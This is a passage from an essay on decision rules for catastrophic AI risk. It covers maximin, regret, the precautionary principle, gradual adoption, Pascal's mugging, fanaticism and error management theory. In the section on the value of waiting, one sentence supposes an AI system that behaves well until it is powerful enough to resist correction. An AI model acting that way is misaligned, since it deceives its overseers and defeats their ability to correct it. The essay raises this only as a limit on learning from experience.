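| Maximax: best best case | 100 | 80 | 0 | Build now |
| Minimax regret: smallest possible regret | 1000 | 60 | 100 | Delay |
| Hurwicz's rule, half weight on the worst case | -450 | 10 | 0 | Delay |
| Best minimum expected value, risk between 0.38% and 3% | 67 | 75.8 | 0 | Delay |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the government would never build the technology, even if a safe one were worth a million points instead of 100. Critics often say that maximin therefore assumes an infinite aversion to risk, which is true of someone who follows the rule despite knowing that the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who has no idea how likely the disaster is isn't ignoring good odds, but they are still ignoring the technology's possible benefits.

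Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, building now is best, so delaying has a regret of 20 and never building has a regret of 100. If it is dangerous, never building is best, so delaying has a regret of 60 and building now has a regret of 1,000. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is delaying, at 60.

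This result seems sensible, but under this rule, adding an option the government won't choose can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose the government could also refuse to build and spend 10 points on defensive research, which would leave it 50 points ahead if the technology is dangerous. The best result in that case is now 50 instead of 0, so delay's largest regret rises to 110. Never building still has a largest regret of 100, and the research option has one of 110, so never building is now the best choice under the rule.

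Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed mixing the worst and best outcomes of each option. Let a be the weight on the worst outcome (some writers put the weight on the best one instead):

- Building now: 100(1 - a) - 1000a = 100 - 1100a
- Building after a delay: 80(1 - a) - 60a = 80 - 140a
- Never building: 0

These are the expected values from the original example, with a in place of p, so the thresholds are again 2.1% and 57%. The weight a acts exactly like a probability of danger because there are only two possibilities and both risky options do worst in the same one. A government that refuses to say whether the risk is 1% or 3% therefore faces the same choice when it sets a.

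The match no longer holds if the options have different worst cases. Suppose that never building a safe technology loses 200 points, because people die of diseases it would have cured. The government then has to assume that the technology is dangerous when it judges the worst case of building, and that it is safe when it judges the worst case of not building, so no single belief about the technology corresponds to *a*.

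Most people are less ignorant than these rules assume. A cautious government could take the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% as the ends of a range, work out each option's expected value at every probability in that range, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It would then choose to delay, as it would if it used the much wider range that Freitas Groff found.

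Someone who partly trusts one estimate can take a weighted average of its expected value and the lowest expected value among the estimates, using their confidence in the favoured estimate as the weight on its value. If the superforecasters' figure is the favoured estimate and the experts' figure is the worst case, building now is better only for someone with more than 35% confidence in the superforecasters. People can then argue about why one group deserves more trust, which is easier than arguing about pessimism.

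### Precautionary principles

Governments have usually expressed extra concern for the worst case through the precautionary principle, which has no agreed definition. Ethics Unwrapped, an education project at the University of Texas, traces it to the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that declaration, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats to the environment. The later Wingspread Declaration went much further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

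The Rio version is hard to oppose because it only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it gives little guidance about how much to do. The Wingspread version is more definite, but Sunstein calls such principles incoherent because precautions can cause harm too. Taken literally, the strong form forbids every option. For example, a government that must not do anything that might be seriously harmful could neither release an AI system that might kill people nor hold back one that might cure them.

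The philosopher Christian Munthe (2015), in *The Price of Precaution*, makes the same point about several speculative technologies. Spaceflight might save humanity from a meteorite, or it might use up enormous resources for no benefit. AI might undermine civilisation, but halting it could remove a defence against other extreme risks. Munthe concludes that precaution brings lost benefits, wasted resources and new dangers, and that the question is how much of these to accept. He thinks a harm should always count at least as much as a benefit of the same size. He also suggests that once one option offers an acceptable mix of risks and chances, a riskier one becomes harder to justify. In the worked example, delay could be that acceptable option. A government would then need a much better reason to build now than the extra 20 points.

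Other writers have rescued the principle by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had defended maximin as a rule for special circumstances only:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept.

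Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so an imagined disaster with no plausible cause doesn't count. He gives the example of a choice between two options with unknown odds. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, so almost anyone would take the second.

Critics often complain that these conditions make the principle trivial, because people obviously should avoid a catastrophe when doing so means giving up almost nothing. Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions, but cutting emissions is expensive, and cheaper food matters a great deal to people who don't have enough of it. If people care about the gains, the hard question is how much of them to give up.

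Sunstein's version allows for some sacrifice. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and choosing caution doesn't bring extremely large losses. This requires rough judgements of size but no probabilities. He also considers it reasonable to choose the option with a far better best case when the worst cases are similar. He warns against applying maximin to every hazard separately, because a society that spent whatever it took to remove one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for a less terrible danger with a 90% chance of happening.

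In the worked example, Sunstein's conditions favour delay over building now. Delay has a worst case of -60 and a best case of 80, while building now has a worst case of -1000 and a best case of 100. The conditions don't favour never building over delay, because that would give up a possible gain of 80 points to avoid a possible loss of 60. The narrow principle therefore leads to delay, while plain maximin leads to never building.

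### Many small steps

A precautionary principle must also specify what counts as a single decision, which isn't obvious in AI development. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains the difficulty in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI system adds a risk of 0.05%. The government would allow each system, but fifty of them would add a total risk of about 2.5%, which it would have forbidden if it had considered them together. Since each system also brings benefits, the principle may even favour releasing each one.

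Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the wider view, given how they have handled climate change. The problem is worse for dangers that build up gradually. She compares them to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly run down their reserves and nothing seems wrong until a shock arrives. A stress test of the whole system might reveal a danger that a review of each bank's latest loan would miss.

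A fixed cap on total risk would help, with each system using up part of it. Dropping the threshold would also help, because expected value counts even a 0.05% risk against each system in proportion to the risk's size, so fifty small risks count roughly as much as one large one. Expected value, though simpler, is therefore more cautious than the precautionary rule when small risks accumulate.

Vredenburgh responds to philosophers who ask how humanity might survive AI and think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. She objects that an official who deliberately left safety rules weak, hoping for such an accident, would be using its victims merely as a means. The accident would also have to be serious enough to cause a ban but not so serious that nobody survived to impose one.

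### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Applying any of these rules to a single, final choice leaves out the value of waiting. A government that delays building a technology can still build it later, but it can't undo an extinction that the technology causes. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

In the worked example, the delay provides time for safeguards, but the government builds the technology regardless of what it learns. Suppose instead that the delay reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and that the government can then abandon it. Delay then yields 80 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, for an expected value of 80 - 80p. If the risk is 60%, delay is worth 32 points instead of -4, which makes it better than never building. But the break-even risk for building now only falls from 2.1% to 2.0%, because the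 safeguards had already removed most of the damage. In this example, the chance to learn matters most to people who think the technology is probably dangerous, because it gives them a reason to keep investigating instead of banning it forever.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology can raise productivity in many industries but may cause great damage, and society learns about the danger over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. Private companies adopt too fast if part of the damage falls on others.

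Adoption can speed up because each year of limited use without an accident lowers the probability that a technology is dangerous. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if dangerous, a 20% chance each year of causing a visible but limited accident. After five years of limited use without an accident, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 3.5%. After eight years it falls to 1.8%, below the threshold for full use in the worked example.

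That only works if limited use would reveal that a technology is dangerous. Nuclear reactors have had partial failures that engineers could study. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would have the same clean record as a safe one, so people would learn very little from the eight years. Waiting is also not fully reversible, because a later launch could not help the people who had died in the meantime. A pause that became permanent would prevent the good outcome just as surely as a disaster would.

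Regulators can plan for the worst without banning a technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how a developer will learn about a risky technology and wants the policy with the best guaranteed result however the developer learns. One such policy is a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experiments. This resembles "regulatory sandboxes", in which governments let companies test new financial products or AI systems on a limited scale. The regulator applies maximin to ignorance about how developers learn, which is narrower than ignorance about whether AI will kill everyone.

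### Should governments apply maximin to AI?

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that when a new technology poses a more than trivial catastrophic risk, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and not wait for better probability estimates. He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson answers that governments have long regulated dangers they couldn't measure, including pandemics and climate change.

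He is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. But he argues that people can roughly estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the chances that researchers will build AI more capable than humans, that it will pursue the wrong goals, and that it will then drive humanity to extinction. He cites past breakthroughs, existing misbehaviour by AI systems, and the species that humans have wiped out. If those estimates are good enough to use, the case for maximin weakens, because its defenders recommend it for situations without reliable probabilities. With the payoffs in the worked example, a 10% risk is enough to make delay far better than building now under ordinary expected value.

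Tokson also says that most AI experts give at least a 10% probability to extinction or something equivalent. In the survey of AI researchers described earlier, that was true for one wording of the question but not for another. The policy he supports is milder than his rule. Plain maximin would lead to a ban, but he welcomed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month.

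AI only partly meets the conditions for maximin. There are no reliable probabilities, but we aren't totally ignorant either, since most forecasts fall between a fraction of a percent and a few tens of percent. A rule that judges each option only by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities fits AI better.

Whether people would care little about the gains depends on what the gains are. If extra wealth loses its value as quickly as it does in Jones's model with a curvature of 2, people in a rich country could give up a lot of growth with little regret. But people who would otherwise die of disease have good reason to care about gains in lifespan, and so do people in poor countries about extra income, which is worth far more to them.

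Even if humanity gave up AI, it could die out from an engineered disease or a war that advanced AI would have helped to prevent. Extinction is then the worst outcome of every option, so plain maximin can't choose between them. Anyone who argues that extinction is more likely with AI than without it is using probabilities, which maximin ignores.

The panel's forecasts suggest that a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people is more likely with AI. They imply a risk of about 5% by 2100 that causes other than AI will lead to such a catastrophe, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. The experts therefore don't seem to expect rapid progress to protect humanity much from other dangers, but they do expect it to increase the danger from AI. These are rough inferences from median answers, and a particular AI system could still do far more good than harm.

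The narrower principles are much easier to apply to the timing of AI than to whether to build it at all. A short delay that allowed useful safety work could avoid a much worse outcome with fairly small losses, as Sunstein's conditions require. But more people die waiting as the delay grows, and the losses eventually become too large to meet those conditions. The conditions also fail if less careful developers use the time to get ahead, because the worst case of waiting may then be as bad as the worst case of building now.

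## Tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses

Cautious rules deliberately give extra weight to the worst case. Under expected value, a single very unlikely outcome can determine the decision even without extra weight, because a large enough value makes up for any probability above zero. If a gain becomes a thousand times less likely but a million times larger, its expected value rises a thousandfold. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, takes an example from Bostrom, who estimated that a future civilisation might support 10^52 human lives. A project with a 1-in-10^30 chance of securing that future would have an expected value of 10^22 lives, over a trillion times the number of people now alive, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

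### A mugger without a gun

Yudkowsky posed the best-known version of this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says that he has magic powers and will repay Pascal tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal values every happy day equally and always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

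Pascal could refuse if his probability fell at least as fast as the promise grew. He reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the money but a much lower chance of 2,000 times, because he doubts that the mugger is so rich. This reply is weaker against magic, since a wizard who can deliver a quadrillion happy days could perhaps deliver a hundred quadrillion as easily. Pascal could also say, as with the dropped pencil, that some other wizard might reward him for refusing. The mugger can reply that his word must count as at least slight evidence in his favour.

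### Fanaticism and the devil's offers

Philosophers use the name "fanaticism" for the general view behind Pascal's choice. On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite good is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Fanaticism follows from ranking options by expected value if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

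Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give $2,000. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run blissful minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has perhaps a 1-in-10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson's intuition is that the donor should prevent the death, but he defends fanaticism, which favours the second charity, because he thinks every way of rejecting it is worse.

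*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to reject gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works, and then repeats the offer.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
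|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Below 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worth making, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first is a fanatic, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they think that at that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. The remaining option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Then "better than" is no longer transitive, and a person could trade in circles forever.

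Timidity affects unlikely prizes as well as those that are already vast and nearly certain, where it may seem reasonable. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a new version, a winning ticket saves 10,000, except that 1% of wins have a fault and save only 999. That is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the prize by ten and saving one fewer person if the fault occurs, a win saves 10^1,003 people without the fault and nobody with it. A timid person who prefers the original raffle has to reject at least one of those improvements.

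Wilkinson also poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If they think some prize at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying both benefits by 1,000 changes their ranking, although each life counts the same as before. If they instead think no prize at those odds is better than even the most trivial sure benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where they would not swap a trivial benefit at the higher probability for an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

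Fanaticism also faces problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though every prize is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore give up any winnings from one game to play again, even though the second game is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar problem arises for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected value. They also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager about God.

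Wilkinson discounts the intuition against fanaticism because people handle small probabilities so badly. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. This is a fair warning, but people are also bad at comparing 10^1,000 years with 10^1,001, and the intuition that each of the devil's trades is worth taking depends on that comparison.

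### Putting a ceiling on value

If value has an upper limit, no prize can be large enough to make up for a sufficiently tiny probability. Suppose no future could be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal. Then the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, too little to justify handing over his wallet. Jones's growth model puts such a limit on the value of wealth, where a limit is easy to believe.

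A ceiling on the value of other people's lives is harder to accept, because the ten-billionth person saved from drowning has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a coin toss in which heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. If 10^10 years is already very close to the ceiling, it would be wrong to increase the happy life on heads to 10^80 years if doing so added one second of misery on tails.

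A ceiling on total value also makes present choices depend on events that nobody can affect. If the ancient Egyptians, or the inhabitants of some distant galaxy, had wonderful lives, the total may already be near the limit, and helping millions of poor people now would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records are forged and the past was terrible. Under a ceiling, its citizens might do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the records are forged than to help everyone in a way that works only if they are genuine, as they almost certainly are. The ceiling then lets a remote possibility dominate the decision, which it was supposed to prevent.

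### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same in 1714. According to Wilkinson, Monton's reason is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to win at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Wilkinson replies that this argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because vast numbers of people make moral choices and some of their unlikely bets will succeed.

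The simple version of the rule fails when every outcome is improbable. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random from a huge range starting at -1. If there are a million possible results, the average prize is about $500,000 and the worst result is losing a dollar. But each result has a one-in-a-million chance, so a player who ignored such chances would have no results left to consider.

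Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very worst and very best results, so the player in Pruss's game would average the rest. This works well until a probability comes close to the threshold. Creating 10^80 happy lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

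Small risks also add up, as they did for the AI systems that each fell below a 1% cap. Wearing a seat belt on one short drive is very unlikely to save the driver's life, but wearing one on every drive is sensible. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this but argues that the example doesn't justify every sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a large payoff, because the driver is reducing an overall risk that is not tiny.

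Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for treating tiny probabilities as zero. Evidence is often too coarse to distinguish 1 in 10^15 from 1 in 10^30, so a person may have no basis for believing any particular tiny number. Unlike Monton's proposal, which changes how much a probability counts, this argument changes what probability to believe. It is easier to defend than Monton's, and it fits Pascal's case because he has no evidence that could support "1 in 10 quadrillion". It doesn't help when the evidence does establish a small probability, as it does for a lottery ticket.

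### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney starts from the principle, which almost nobody disputes, that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney proposes that people may choose any option that no other option dominates.

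Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the principle stronger than it looks. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Considered alone, neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates, because the gamble gives a better chance of a gain and doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a loss. But someone who cares about the total good in the world is also very unsure about that total, whatever they choose. Take any target for the total. Winning the gamble lifts the total to the target if the rest of the world is up to two lives short, and losing drags it below if the rest of the world exceeds the target by less than one life. When the uncertainty is wide enough, all totals near the target are about equally likely, so the gamble is about twice as likely to lift the total to the target as to drag it below. This holds for every target,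 so the gamble dominates.

Tarsney tests this by assuming modest uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world, with a 95% chance that it lies within a range of 1,000 lives. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Expected value favours the gamble if the chance of success is above 25%, and dominance requires taking it if that chance is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 people, the thresholds are 0.025% for expected value and 0.3% for dominance. The two rules nearly agree in ordinary cases but diverge as the possible gain grows and its probability shrinks.

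Tarsney compares saving one life for certain with taking a small chance of an astronomically valuable future. On Tarsney's view, people must take the chance if it has the higher expected value and its probability is above a threshold of no more than about one in a billion. They may refuse at odds like 1 in 10^30. By the same reasoning, the threshold would be about one in a million if the sure option saved a thousand lives.

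This is the most attractive of the three escapes because it derives the threshold from an accepted principle. But it still makes the right choice depend on distant galaxies, or at least on people's uncertainty about them. Tarsney thinks one in a billion is conservative, and greater uncertainty about the universe would lower the threshold and require people to accept gambles with even smaller chances of success. Below the threshold, his rule permits both accepting and refusing, so a government could not use it to determine which is better.

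### When the expected loss is infinite

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of costing $10 billion, a 1% chance of costing $100 billion, a 0.1% chance of costing $1 trillion, and so on. Each possible loss adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were twenty times less likely instead of ten, the possible losses would add $1 billion, $500 million, $250 million and so on, for a total of $2 billion.

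In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that the expected harm from climate change can behave like the first series, a result he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases, so the probability of warming falls slowly as the warming gets more extreme. Weitzman measured the harm in utility, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero in the functions economists commonly use, even though people can't lose more money than they have. The expected loss then has no finite value, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would justify almost any expense to reduce the danger.

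William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes has to fall slowly enough, and the harm from losing consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society must also be unable to learn about the danger and change course in time. Nordhaus found the condition on harm hard to believe, because it implies that people would pay unlimited amounts to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin.

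The theorem's infinite loss depends on some outcomes being worse than death. In Jones's function with a curvature of 2, for example, a year of life at a thousandth of today's American consumption has a utility of -993, while death has a utility of 0. If nothing can be worse than death, the loss is at most 6 for each year of life at today's average consumption. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat human extinction as infinitely bad. Nordhaus's condition about learning is less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because warming gives governments decades to respond.

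### The same arithmetic for paradise

The mathematics is the same for gains. If probability falls slowly enough as the possible benefits grow, the expected benefit is infinite. When both the gains and the losses of an option behave this way, its expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, and the difference between them is undefined. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism as a willingness to make significant sacrifices for the slightest change in the chance of extreme disaster or of an enormous good. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) describes a donor who can either save a thousand lives for certain or pay for research on a mythical substance that has a remote chance of giving humanity a long and glorious future.

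An opponent of AI could argue for a permanent ban because there is a 1-in-10^20 chance that AI will create 10^52 lives of misery. An enthusiast could argue for building it this year because there is a 1-in-10^20 chance that any delay will forfeit 10^52 happy lives. In an expected-value calculation, each possibility counts as 10^32 lives, which makes every cured disease and ordinary accident irrelevant. The decision then depends on whether one of the probabilities is 2 in 10^20 instead, and no evidence could settle that. Anyone who dismisses the first argument because its probability is too small has to dismiss the second as well.

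Some people might treat enormous gains and enormous losses differently because they think that misery has no limit while happiness does. Beckstead and Thomas give this some support, since they find it especially implausible that further years of suffering matter less and less. But this is a claim about value that needs its own defence. It also leaves anyone who holds it vulnerable to a mugger who threatens enormous suffering, though not to one who promises enormous happiness.

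### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this charge in 2015 after a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. People there had told him that reducing the risk from AI was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. Matthews objected that this argument works only if someone can distinguish a probability of 10^-15 from one of 10^-50, and that nobody can do so.

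He was right about that argument, but most concern about AI doesn't depend on it. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is about 38 trillion times Pascal's probability, and the AI experts' 3% is higher. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, not counting future people. Even the public's lower answer, 1 in 30 million, is above Tarsney's one in a billion.

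The charge still has some force, because those figures are open to doubt. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that people who are merely uncertain about Matthews's points should move their estimates towards 50%, not towards zero. That goes too far, because ignorance is no better a reason for 50% than for 0.1%. But doubt alone can't bring the risk down to the level of a Pascal's mugging. As with the Shuttle engineers' estimate, if the experts' 3% has even a 1% chance of being right, the risk is at least 0.03%, far above one in a billion.

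The charge is stronger when applied to one person's contribution. Suppose that $10 billion of safety research would lower the risk of extinction from 3% to 2.9%, and that every dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 donation would then lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. That probability is below Tarsney's threshold, but the donation would still save an expected 0.8 of a life among people now alive, compared with half a life if it went to the malaria charity in Wilkinson's example. These figures are invented, and if the research were ten times less effective, the malaria charity would be a much better choice.

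Defenders of such donations compare them with political campaigning. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes an estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody calls volunteers victims of Pascal's mugging. The comparison is sound, though limited. If ten million donors each ignored their own 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction, they would together give up a 1-in-1,000 chance. Handing over a wallet in Pascal's mugging, however, doesn't contribute to a larger effort that is likely to work.

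But a small contribution to a real cause can still be a case of Pascal's mugging if its value comes from an astronomically valuable future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and justifies the request with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. By that reasoning, almost any favour could be worth more than saving a life today.

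Government decisions, by contrast, can change the risk by amounts that matter on any of these views. A law that cut the risk from 3% to 2.5% would have a 1-in-200 chance of preventing extinction, though it is hard to know whether a law would have that effect. Matthews also worried that work on AI safety might speed up the development of AI. The smaller the intended benefit, the more easily such a side effect could cancel it. A donor who hopes to lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion would need to be confident that the donation doesn't raise it by as much.

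## When erring towards alarm is the better policy

People can sensibly act on a small probability even when the stakes aren't astronomical. A home smoke detector reacts to burnt toast far more often than to fires, but most people keep one because a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed fire could kill them. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies the same reasoning to the body in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). Coughing, vomiting and anxiety do little harm compared with the dangers they protect against, so a healthy body will often produce them when nothing is wrong.

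This reasoning can justify acting on a danger that is probably not real. Defenders of alarm often confuse this with the separate question of whether it can also justify believing that the danger is more likely than the evidence suggests.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when:

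p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. In 1,000 situations at that risk, taking the precaution every time costs 1,000, and on average 999 of the alarms are false. Ignoring every alarm leads to one disaster on average, which also costs 1,000. At a risk of 0.2%, an average of 998 alarms are still false, but ignoring every alarm would cost 2,000 on average, while the precautions would still cost 1,000.

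This is a simpler form of the break-even risk from the worked example, which divided the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here a false alarm costs C and a miss costs L - C, because someone who ignores a real danger still saves the cost of the precaution, so the combined cost is L.

Nesse gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. If running uses 100 calories and an attack would be as bad as losing 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. He concludes that 99% of its escapes will be false alarms, but that is true only of noises right at the threshold. If some noises mean a lion half the time, a smaller share of its escapes will be false alarms. A good policy can therefore produce a long run of false alarms, but so can a detector that goes off at random, so such a run isn't evidence that the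 policy is good.

The threshold is higher for a less effective precaution. If a precaution prevents only half the loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 0.2%, instead of 0.1%. Better information reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe.

### Error management theory

Some psychologists think that this asymmetry in human judgement evolved. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argued that if one kind of mistake consistently did our ancestors more harm than the opposite kind, natural selection would have favoured minds that made the less harmful mistake more often, even if they made more mistakes overall.

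Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, worked out how strong the bias should be. Their rule is to treat a danger as real when the evidence satisfies this condition:

P(evidence | danger) / P(evidence | no danger) > (P(no danger) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(danger) × cost of a miss)

In their example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, moving away from a stick does 1 unit of harm, and failing to notice a snake does up to 50. At 50, the right side is 9/50, or 0.18, so the animal should move away even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce the shape it sees. Because snakes are also rarer, the chance that such a shape is a snake is only about 2%. If missing a snake did no more harm than a needless retreat, the right side would be 9, and the animal should usually assume it is looking at a stick.

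The best evidence for an inherited bias comes from hearing. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, people judged a sound growing louder to be moving faster than a matching sound growing quieter, and to be closer when both were the same distance away. Haselton and Nettle explain this as a safety margin, because it is better to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late.

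The evidence about social judgements is weaker. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because a missed opportunity used to harm men more than a rejection did, and that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. In their first study, of 217 students, women rated men as more reluctant to commit than men rated other men. Men saw more sexual interest than women did in women's behaviour, such as smiling at a party, but also in other men's behaviour. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, studied 277 speed dates and found that men overestimated their partner's interest more than women did only when the men were interested themselves. These men may have assumed that their partner felt the same way.

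Even if the theory is right, it favours alarm only in some cases. When missing an opportunity is the worse mistake, it predicts too much optimism, which is why Haselton and Nettle call people paranoid optimists. Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it is an extreme case. On his figures, the average person would lose 40 years of life in a disastrous launch but miss out on 1,360 if a safe one were refused. Anyone who accepted those figures would use the smoke detector principle to argue for launching.

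Inherited biases would also suit the dangers our ancestors faced, which did not include AI. Fox (2024) suggests that people instead learn when to lower their standard of evidence, from experience and from what others tell them. Learning this way would be more flexible, but nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe to learn from.

### Cautious actions and accurate beliefs

An animal can run from a 1% chance of a lion without believing that the chance is higher. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make this their main objection to error management theory. They imagine George Clooney in a bar, where a missed opportunity would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he approaches any woman with at least a 1% chance of welcoming him. If he knows that 2% of women would welcome him, he approaches every woman and gets slapped 98% of the time, so he looks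 deluded even though his beliefs are accurate.

They make the same point about approaching sounds. It is better to expect an object too early than too late, but better still to estimate its arrival correctly and move out of the way in time. A distorted belief helps only if something prevents people from forming the belief their evidence supports, for example if the calculation would take too much brainpower.

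That excuse for overestimating danger may work for an animal in the grass, but it is much weaker for a government, which can write down a probability separately from its threshold for acting and take months to compare the two. The evidence on AI catastrophe is also thin, so nobody knows its true probability, but a government can still use the range the evidence supports without moving it upwards.

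An experiment in Zurich with 670 people shows how strongly the costs of errors affect choices when the odds stay the same. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, asked participants to guess whether a hidden colour was red (a one-third chance) or blue (two-thirds). Each participant first saw a private hint that was right 60% of the time, so a hint of red raised the chance of red to 43%.

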